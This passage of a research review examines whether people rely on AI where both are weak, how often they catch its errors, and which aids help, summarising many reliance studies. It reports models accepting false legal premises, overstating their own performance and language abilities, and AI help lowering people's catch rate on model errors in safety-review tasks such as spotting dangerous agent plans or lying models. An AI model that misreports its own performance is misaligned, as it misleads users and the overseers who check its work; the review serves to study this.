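More recent models do respond to how well a person writes. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese speakers, mostly for help with writing, into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models with downloadable weights. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same faults, which is a problem for people who want a model to make up for their weak English.

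Overall response quality also fell when requests were less fluent. Each step down on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as spelling or the development of ideas, was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of response quality. If the effect is linear, going from the best to the worst level on one aspect would lower quality by up to 0.42 points. In the same data, a model ten times as large scored only about 0.21 points higher.

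Another language model gave the quality ratings, which correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55). The ratings also measure writing help rather than factual accuracy, so Zhou, Lin and Jurgens's result is similar to the earlier finding but does not replicate it. Part of the drop may come from missing information, because the worst requests were vague as well as clumsy. A vague request forces any assistant to guess, as when patients leave out symptoms.

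### Questions that contain a mistake

People who are new to a subject can ask questions based on false premises. Dahl and colleagues tested the models on such questions by asking about dissenting opinions that a judge had never written, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent existed in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and it gave a year for 53% of the cases that had never been overruled. Google's PaLM 2 accepted the false premise nearly every time.

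Llama 2 almost never did, but it often rejected the question by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist.

An AI's accuracy can depend on what the user knows, even when the question is about the same fact, because a mistaken user may ask a question that assumes something false. A lawyer might ask whether a judge dissented and correctly be told no, while a beginner who assumes the judge dissented might ask what the dissent argued and get an invented summary. The beginner would also struggle to notice the error, because the answer confirms what she already believed.

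Dahl and colleagues wrote the false premises themselves, so their results don't show how often real beginners ask such questions. They also tested models from 2023. The four models' rates of accepting false premises ranged from nearly 0% to 100% on the same test, which suggests that acceptance depends a great deal on how a developer trains a model. The old rates are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots.

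### Where models do well and people do badly

Much recent evidence goes against the second claim. By late 2026, AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics that specialists had left open. A student who struggles with calculus and asks one of these systems for help is relying on AI in a subject where she is weak and it is very strong.

Specialised knowledge can show the same pattern. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested. Most patients, and presumably many doctors outside the field, would do much worse. However, these questions are much more clearly structured than a patient's history.

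In some kinds of work, how hard people find a task predicts little about whether a model will get it wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools studies in which models marked students' short answers. The models did not reliably do worse on questions where human markers disagreed more. Human markers disagree when the marking scheme is vague or the answer is ambiguous, whereas models often have trouble with children's spelling. A teacher who checked the model's marks only on answers she found hard to mark would therefore miss some of its errors.

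The remaining errors in strong models seem to depend more on how easily someone can check an answer than on how hard people find the task. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code, where a computer can check whether a solution works. Training is harder where success is vague or slow to show. In November 2026, METR added tasks of this kind to its tests, and Newsroom America described two of them. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the ones they scored to be useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

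On such tasks, the AI is weak where experts are comparatively strong, so their weaknesses don't overlap. But beginners may be no better at these tasks than the AI. They would also struggle to recognize a poor answer, since even the developers had no easy way to check answers of this kind.

In medical genetics, the models' few errors clustered in questions about recent science and questions that required Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability in the light of new evidence. People find that kind of reasoning hard too, so they may still share some weaknesses with the models even in a field where the models are excellent on average. Models from different companies also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's might take their agreement as confirmation when both are wrong.

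### Whether models signal their own uncertainty

An overlap of weaknesses would do less harm if people were warned when a model was likely to be wrong. In the 2024 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, they mostly were not. Early models often failed to give a usable answer, and later models gave plausible wrong answers in many of these cases. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost disappeared. Non-answers also did not become reliably more common on harder items, where a warning would have been most useful. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on items they recognised as hard. Only easy additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, the anagrams probably because anyone can check whether the letters match.

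Dahl and colleagues compared the models' confidence in their legal answers with how often those answers were true. They measured confidence by asking each question ten more times and counting how often the model repeated its main answer. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 gave fewer false answers than PaLM 2, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger, at 0.19 compared with 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a more accurate model's confidence can be a worse guide to which of its answers to doubt.

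Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a study in which failing at a task did not help chatbots judge their own performance either. Researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and recognising hand-drawn sketches, and to estimate their scores afterwards. Both groups began overconfident, but people then lowered their estimates. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, expected chatbots to show much better judgement on questions they can settle by searching the web, such as the population of London.

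Asking a model what it is good at also has limits. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), models' answers consistently overstated how many languages they could handle, and changed with the wording of the question. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 134 languages passed a check at least once, but only English passed on all 20 wordings and their repeats. A speaker of a less common language who asked the model whether to trust it could get different answers on different days.

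Models also have trouble judging their users' limits. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that as models got larger, their estimates of which questions were hard increasingly agreed with each other, but not with the difficulties students actually had. A chatbot that knows the material could still fail to warn a student about the step she is most likely to get wrong.

One participant solved 122 of the 200 Dutch puzzles and left 47 of the other 78 blank. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 25. It gave a wrong word for 18 of them and left seven blank because it ran out of space to reason. Thirteen of the wrong words fitted two of the three clues. The instructions asked for a single word, so the model could not express doubt, as it might have done in conversation. Without such a warning, a user who could not solve the puzzle herself would see a word that mostly fits.

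## Laboratory experiments: when people turn to AI

AI systems' errors on hard questions do the most harm if people use AI mainly for hard questions. To test whether they do, researchers vary the difficulty of tasks, or compare people of different skill, and record how much participants use an AI. Some experiments show participants the AI's answer and measure how far they change their own. Others ask participants to decide whether to hand a task to the AI without seeing its answer. Because these participants can't judge the answer itself, they have to decide based on how capable they think they and the AI are.

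### Harder tasks

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) showed people photographs of crowds and asked how many people were in each. Participants guessed, saw advice and guessed again. The researchers attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people, but only the label differed. They measured reliance by the weight a person gave the advice. Someone who guesses 100, reads 200 and changes to 150 has moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5.

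In the first of three experiments, which had 1,500 participants in total, people gave advice about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. They gave an algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than a crowd's, and this gap was about 0.04 wider on hard photographs. The 0.04 difference was almost the same in all three experiments, including the third, where half of the advice was twice the true number. But it was small, and most of the increase in reliance from easy to hard photographs applied to both sources of advice.

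These results support the first claim as a comparison between one person's easy and hard tasks, but not as a comparison between weak and strong people, because accurate and inaccurate participants did not differ significantly in how much they favoured the algorithm over the crowd. Bogert and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with different results on difficulty. In one, difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, and in the other, people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder.

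Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, created a difference in skill between two prediction tasks. Their 611 participants played a farmer predicting how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For one crop, participants got a hint that wind matters a great deal and temperature not at all. For the other, they had to work out the relationship alone. They studied 20 example rounds, made ten practice predictions for each crop with feedback, and then made ten more for money. Each time, they could hand the prediction to an AI whose answer they had not seen.

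The hint improved people's predictions, which were off by about 8 to 9 thousand gallons on average for the crop with the hint and by 12 to 14 thousand for the other. When the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, people handed over about half of the easy predictions and about three quarters of the hard ones. The AI was off by only about 2.5 thousand gallons on either crop, so nearly everyone should have handed over every prediction. People relied on the AI more where they were weaker, as the first claim predicts, but they relied on it too little where they were stronger.

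### Feeling weak and being weak

Harder tasks usually make people both less accurate and less confident. Participants in the photograph experiments were less sure of their guesses on hard pictures, and a quarter of the farmers had no confidence in their predictions for the hard crop, compared with 5% for the easy one. Neither study can separate the effect of low accuracy from that of low confidence.

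In the event-planning study described earlier, Colombatto and colleagues measured self-confidence directly and found that people with less of it were more likely to ask for the AI's advice. But participants requested advice for 81% of the events overall, and 126 of the 200 requested it every time. Among people who asked, those with less self-confidence submitted plans closer to the AI's text. Overall, 53% of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 5% of those written without advice.

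The study does not show whether these people were right to feel weak, because nobody who took the advice also planned the same event alone. Among people who declined it, Colombatto and colleagues found some sign that the more confident wrote more complete plans, but the margin of error includes no relationship. The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice included that step in 15% of their plans, and people who declined it included it in 30%. Confidence made no detectable difference to how often people included the step.

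In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 participants saw the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Someone who turns to an AI because she feels weak at a task may therefore become more confident in her own ability, even if she hasn't improved.

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that mainly examined how well people know their own limits. In the two main studies, 902 participants chose one of ten labels for each of a series of pictures of animals and everyday objects. They could label each picture themselves or hand it to an image-recognition AI, without seeing its answer or learning afterwards who had been right. In another condition, the AI handed pictures to people. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone only when the AI decided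 which pictures to hand over.

The participants were not prejudiced against the AI. When the researchers taught them to answer if they were certain and hand over the picture if they were not, they did so consistently. Yet their results improved only slightly, because their certainty was a poor guide to where they were weak. They were often certain about wrong answers and uncertain about right ones.

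People did much better in a similar task in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). The researchers distorted 256 pictures to varying degrees and asked 132 people to sort them into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For three quarters of the pictures, participants could see an AI's suggestions, shaded more darkly the more confident the AI was. The AI was less accurate than people for one third of the participants, about as accurate for another third, and more accurate for the rest.

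All three groups were more accurate with their AI than without it, even the group whose AI was worse than they were. They scored nearly as well as if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it, which is about the best anyone could do by combining the two. Low confidence did not lead them to over-rely, even though the AI was often wrong on the pictures they felt unsure about. They did far better on those pictures than they would have by always accepting its answer, which is a direct counterexample to the worry that people over-rely on AI where both are weak.

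Participants could see the AI's shading when they stated their confidence, so its uncertainty may have made them less confident. That could make the overlap look larger than it was.

Several differences could explain why these participants used the AI so much better than those of Fügener and colleagues. They saw its answer before choosing, they could see how confident it was, and they learned the correct label after every picture. The categories were also familiar to anybody. A person who asks a chatbot about tax law sees its answer but seldom has the other advantages.

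### People who overrate themselves

If people rely on AI where they feel weak, those who are weak and don't know it should rely on it too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked for this in a study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of poor performers to overestimate how well they have done. In the study, 249 people answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments, saw an AI's answer to each and could then change their own. After each set of six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on four of the six questions in each set.

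| Self-assessment on the first six questions | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| Correct | 53% | 58% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 45% |

Of the 63 people with the lowest scores, 46 had overrated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 with the highest scores. When they disagreed with the AI, the low scorers switched to its answer 27% of the time, compared with 46% for the high scorers. This appears to contradict the first claim, since the low scorers needed the AI more but used it less.

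This comparison has a problem. He and colleagues grouped people by the scores they got after seeing the AI's advice, so how much people relied on the AI affected which group they were put in. Suppose two people would each get two of the six questions right alone, and each estimates that she got four. One adopts all of the AI's answers, four of which are right, and counts as judging herself correctly. The other ignores the AI, scores two and counts as overrating herself. They differ only in their reliance on the AI. Some of the gap between the groups must come from this effect, and the published averages don't show how much.

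A tutorial gave a more direct test of whether overrating oneself causes under-reliance, because correcting the overrating should then increase reliance. Half of the participants worked through four questions with the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 overraters who took the tutorial switched slightly more often afterwards, in 36% of disagreements instead of 31%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The study was probably too small to detect a modest effect.

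Among people who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial. He and colleagues suggest that these people became overconfident or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. Part of the fall would probably have happened without the tutorial, because everyone in this group had first scored higher than they expected, and some of those scores must have been due to luck.

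The evidence that overconfident people under-rely is therefore weaker than it first appears, but the idea fits the older finding that operators rely on a machine more the more their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. It also implies that an AI's errors on hard tasks affect people who feel weak at them, including some who are better than they think. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who gets 30% of hard tasks right, believes she gets 90% right. She will do those tasks herself. This lowers her accuracy by 30 percentage points if the AI would have got 60% right, and raises it by ten if the AI would have got only 20% right. Either way, the AI's errors on those tasks don't affect her, because she never asks it about them.

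### Weak and strong quiz teams

Most of these participants were doing unfamiliar tasks for a small payment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied skilled people who wanted to win. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw its two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

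The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have. Both rates are very low, but under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

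On about half of the questions, teams had no answer or little confidence in the one they had. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, as the first claim predicts. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so relying on it was mostly sensible.

Gor and colleagues also plotted how often each team made the two errors. They single out a weak team that over-relied and a strong team that under-relied, while teams in the middle struck the best balance. This would fit the worry well, but the evidence is thin because there were only nine teams. Gor and colleagues also conclude that skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. In addition, a weak team has few correct answers to give up, so its rate of over-reliance is based on few questions.

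Another part of the contest let the AIs answer on their own, at the risk of losing points for the team. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and they did so up to 30% more often on topics the AIs were bad at, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The exception was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily. Players could hear each wrong answer and see the points it lost them, and they relied less on the AIs where the AIs were weak.

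When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time, up from 3.9%.

### Whether errors on one task change trust in another

Crichton's newspaper reader notices errors in the field he knows and then trusts the paper on everything else. The farming experiment also tested something similar. For some participants, Erlei and colleagues gave the AI large errors on one crop but kept it as good as possible on the other. The table shows how many predictions people handed over to the AI. Each cell has two figures because the researchers ran everything twice, first with small random variations in how much water the crops needed and then with rare but large ones.

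| The AI's predictions | Easy predictions handed over | Hard predictions handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Good for both crops | 46% and 52% | 78% and 71% |
| Bad for the hard crop | 35% and 41% | about 37% and 32% |
| Bad for the easy crop | about 28% and 20% | 73% and 82% |

(The approximate figures combine the separate rates that Erlei and colleagues give for people who predicted better than the AI and people who predicted worse.)

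When the AI was bad at predicting the hard crop, people also trusted it less with the easy crop, where it was no worse. But errors on the easy crop, which people understood, did not reliably make them more cautious about using the AI for the hard crop, which they didn't understand. In one version of the experiment, people handed the AI slightly fewer predictions for the hard crop, which may have been chance, and in the other they handed over significantly more.

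That was the right response here, although it resembles Gell-Mann amnesia, because the AI was still excellent on the hard crop and people had seen its record there. Crichton's reader has no such record for the foreign pages, so the errors in his own field are some of the best evidence he has of their reliability. The experiment doesn't show what people would do in his position.

Of these experiments, the one in the second row of the table comes closest to testing the worry, because both the people and the AI were weak on the hard crop. Reliance there fell by more than half, and people no longer handed over many more hard predictions than easy ones. Most people stopped turning to the AI where they were weak once they could see its errors. But the adjustment was incomplete, since people still gave the AI between a quarter and a third of the hard predictions, even though about three quarters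 of participants now predicted that crop better than it did.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether errors carry over, by comparing failures on simple tasks with failures on difficult ones. It showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex, depending on the participant. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The rules made it best to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

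People who had seen more failures bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a gap that could be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures would make the AI seem unpredictable. Failures on easy tasks therefore don't seem to be a particularly strong warning, although users could recognise them more readily than failures on hard tasks.

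People also reacted weakly to the number of failures. Someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding nine times in ten should have bid about 45 cents, and someone who expected it to succeed half the time should have bid about 25. The observed success rates justified a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted that they could get the AI to succeed, however well it had done before. The reported bids are also averages over all the new diagrams, so a person who avoided the AI only for the kind of diagram it had failed on could look the same as one who trusted it slightly less with everything.

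### Who decides where the AI is weak

In all of these studies, the researchers strongly influenced where the AI would go wrong. He and colleagues had the AI answer four of six questions correctly. *Adapting to the algorithm*, in which people judged the direction of moving dots, fixed the algorithm's accuracy at 70% and told participants so. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues distorted their pictures, making them harder for both people and the AI, which helped produce the overlap they found. The quiz organisers instead asked for questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths. Erlei and colleagues could make the AI perform badly for either crop by changing a formula.

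This control lets researchers see how people respond when their weaknesses overlap with the AI's and when they don't. It also means the experiments cannot show how often these weaknesses overlap when people bring their own questions to an AI.

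## Laboratory experiments: whether people catch the AI's errors, and what helps

An AI's mistakes do little harm if the people using it notice them. A person can catch a mistake without knowing the right answer, by doubting what the AI said and leaving the question open. The third claim is that people catch fewer mistakes in areas where they are weaker.

### When neither the person nor the AI knows

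*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which both the people and the AI were weak. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few people write about such details online, so the language model (Step 3.5 Flash) had little relevant training data and got nearly every question wrong. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

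In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. The gap was wider in that experiment, with 44% declined without the AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it.

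| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% right with the AI. They lost about two thirds of the right answers they would have given without it, which means that many participants gave up an answer they knew or could have guessed.

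Only the third experiment asked people how confident they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Payment made people consult the AI a little less and raised their accuracy with the AI by five to seven points. Even so, paid participants with the AI in the fourth experiment lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those without it, and they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Paid participants in the third experiment overestimated how likely they were to be right. They rated their confidence at 73.5 with the AI, well above the 50% at which answering pays with these stakes, so answering was sensible given what they believed.

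Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions and a model so that people and the AI would both be weak. The results therefore show what happens in that situation, but not how often it occurs. The three newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered these questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The experiments also had no easy questions for comparison. People might have followed wrong answers almost as readily on films they had seen the week before.

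### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

An AI can also repeat a mistake that people are already inclined to make. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

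In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven puzzles of this type, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

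People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. Many people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. If those who consulted the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as those who didn't, only about a third of their wrong answers replaced a right one. Average confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

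A 30-second time limit in the second experiment made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

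This improvement is much larger than the one in the film experiments. Feedback probably helped by showing people that the chatbot made mistakes. Effort also helps more with puzzles than with film questions. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles on their own, up from 42.4%, but thinking harder doesn't help someone who doesn't know a film detail such as the colour of a turtle. Incentives therefore seem most useful to people who have skill that they aren't using. People who lack the knowledge need to decline to answer, and payment raised the share of film questions that people with the AI declined by at most about six points.

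Even people with payment and feedback solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, well below what they managed alone.

### When the average hides missed errors

A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks closer to real checking work. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. At least three people answered each question alone, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers used the most common answer in each group as that group's answer.

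People alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On the questions that Sonnet got right, people alone were right about 76% of the time. On those it got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time. So people and the model had considerable trouble with the same questions, even before anyone saw the model's answers. (The researchers had picked tasks on which both make mistakes, so the overlap may be different elsewhere.)

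One kind of help showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The other kind used Google's Gemini to split each question into parts. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini, which made up for most or all of the loss.

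An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the help was harmless or mildly useful. If it employed people to catch the model's errors, though, it would have lost about two fifths of their corrections.

Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational because the people who answered with help may have differed from those who answered alone. Such differences seem unlikely to explain why the drops were so similar with two different models. The help could also have contained its own errors, since the assistants could not search the web and the models in the comparison sometimes could.

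Accuracy also dropped with help on a task people already did well. When detailed plans were dangerous, people alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they had the candidate answers and 84.9% when the question was split into parts.

### How much skill protects people

Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three quarters lower for participants who scored one standard deviation higher. For example, if one participant followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher would follow about 48%.

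This supports the third claim as a comparison between people, but the second experiment, with 485 people, found no such relationship. Shaw and Nave still conclude from all three experiments that people with lower scores are more likely to accept wrong answers. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, since it mattered in both experiments.

*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing* varied what people knew about the task, instead of comparing people whose knowledge already differed. In this 2025 study, participants looked for defects in video games with the help of a model that described each scene. When the model's description was wrong, they were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% without the model. Participants who were also given detailed knowledge about the task were right 44.5% of the time, no worse than people working alone, even though the model still made mistakes. But the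 knowledge may have helped them find defects directly, without making them better at noticing bad descriptions.

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always act on the problems they noticed, and changed their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. The study had no novices for comparison, so it can't show how much expertise helped.

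A weak user could make up for some of this by rechecking the answers she feels least sure about, but people seem to judge their own performance badly after using an AI. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues with logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 questions. They scored about 13, roughly three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. They were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

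The second experiment had 452 participants. Among those who worked alone, the lowest scorers overrated themselves most, which is the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. Among those who used ChatGPT, low and high scorers overrated themselves by similar amounts. Offering a bonus for an accurate estimate didn't make the estimates more accurate.

The scores include ChatGPT's help, and most participants pasted in the questions and accepted the replies, so a high scorer wasn't necessarily good at logic. The experiments therefore don't show that skilled people become as bad at judging themselves as unskilled people. They do suggest that feeling sure of an answer is a poor reason for anyone to skip checking it. People who knew more about AI were, if anything, more confident and worse at estimating their scores.

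### Telling people how confident the AI is

If users can't judge an answer, the AI could warn them when it is likely to be wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI's advice, with a phrase (in Italian) describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people had been right on about 26%, not much better than guessing.

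On eight puzzles, the AI's wording was highly confident when its answer was right and slightly confident when its answer was wrong. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the researchers reversed the wording, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The wording was moderately confident on the remaining five.

Misleading wording made people more likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measure automation bias by dividing how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one by how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 with accurate wording and 0.46 with misleading wording. A similar ratio, which divides how often people kept a wrong answer by how often they switched to the AI's right one, rose from 0.54 to 6.29. People mostly ignored good advice when the AI sounded unsure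 of it. Making a chatbot hedge every answer would probably reduce over-reliance but cause a great deal of under-reliance.

This remedy seems to work for unskilled people, since nearly everyone was weak at these puzzles and using the label took no skill at logic. But good labels are hard to produce. On the eight puzzles with accurate wording, the label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real system can do.

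Shi and colleagues measured how well two models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was no better than chance on questions about spotting deception, so a label based on it would not help an unskilled user judge which answers were right.

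Developers could also use confidence to choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so that the user wouldn't have to. Shi and colleagues calculated that a perfect choice between unaided people and Sonnet would be right 78.0% of the time. They then tried selection rules in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. In the picture-labelling experiments of Fügener and colleagues, letting the AI decide which pictures to hand to people did work well, perhaps because its confidence was a better guide there.

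### Candidate answers and smaller parts

Showing people more than one answer, which might encourage them to compare the options, helped mainly on questions the model got right in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the low-confidence questions, seeing GPT-5-mini's two candidate answers raised the accuracy of members of the public from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

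Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting the candidates in random order and hiding which one the model preferred, but it didn't work. When the model's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a candidate picked the right one in a test of spotting lies, and 16% did in a test based on emotional conversations. Picking at random from the three candidates would have found it a third of the time.

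So even without a label, people found the model's top wrong answer more attractive than the right one. The reasons given for it may have been more persuasive, or people may have held the same misconception. Choosing the best of three answers takes much the same knowledge as noticing that one answer is wrong, so a person without that knowledge gains little from the extra options.

Splitting a question into parts is meant to direct people's effort to the places where the AI is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, left roughly a fifth of them to people and combined the results. The effect varied enormously:

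| Type of question | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 points |
| Finding facts | +10 points |
| Spotting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

Most of these figures come from 30 questions or fewer, so they are rough. The gain on long texts is very unlikely to have come from people's work on the difficult parts, since the model left them only 0.5% of all parts. Splitting didn't help with deception because the model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and gave people no questions about whether the other party was behaving suspiciously.

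Both of the academic tests require specialist knowledge that most participants lacked, yet accuracy rose on one and fell sharply on the other, so it is unclear whether splitting questions into parts helps unskilled people. It probably depends on whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and on whether people do any of the parts themselves. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI filled in 96% of the parts on the largest set of questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers again, which splitting was supposed to avoid.

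### Evidence that people can check

An AI can also show people the evidence it has found without telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of help with fact-checking on claims where the AI had low confidence. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims it judged wrongly, accuracy was 61.5% in one condition and 64.0% in the other, which was not a significant difference. No other form of help in the study improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

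*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found larger benefits in legal paperwork. A court can issue a default judgment when a person sued over a debt never responds, and someone has to check that the creditor's documents meet the requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, people made 62% fewer errors about the balance the lender had written off, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the time limit for suing had passed. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

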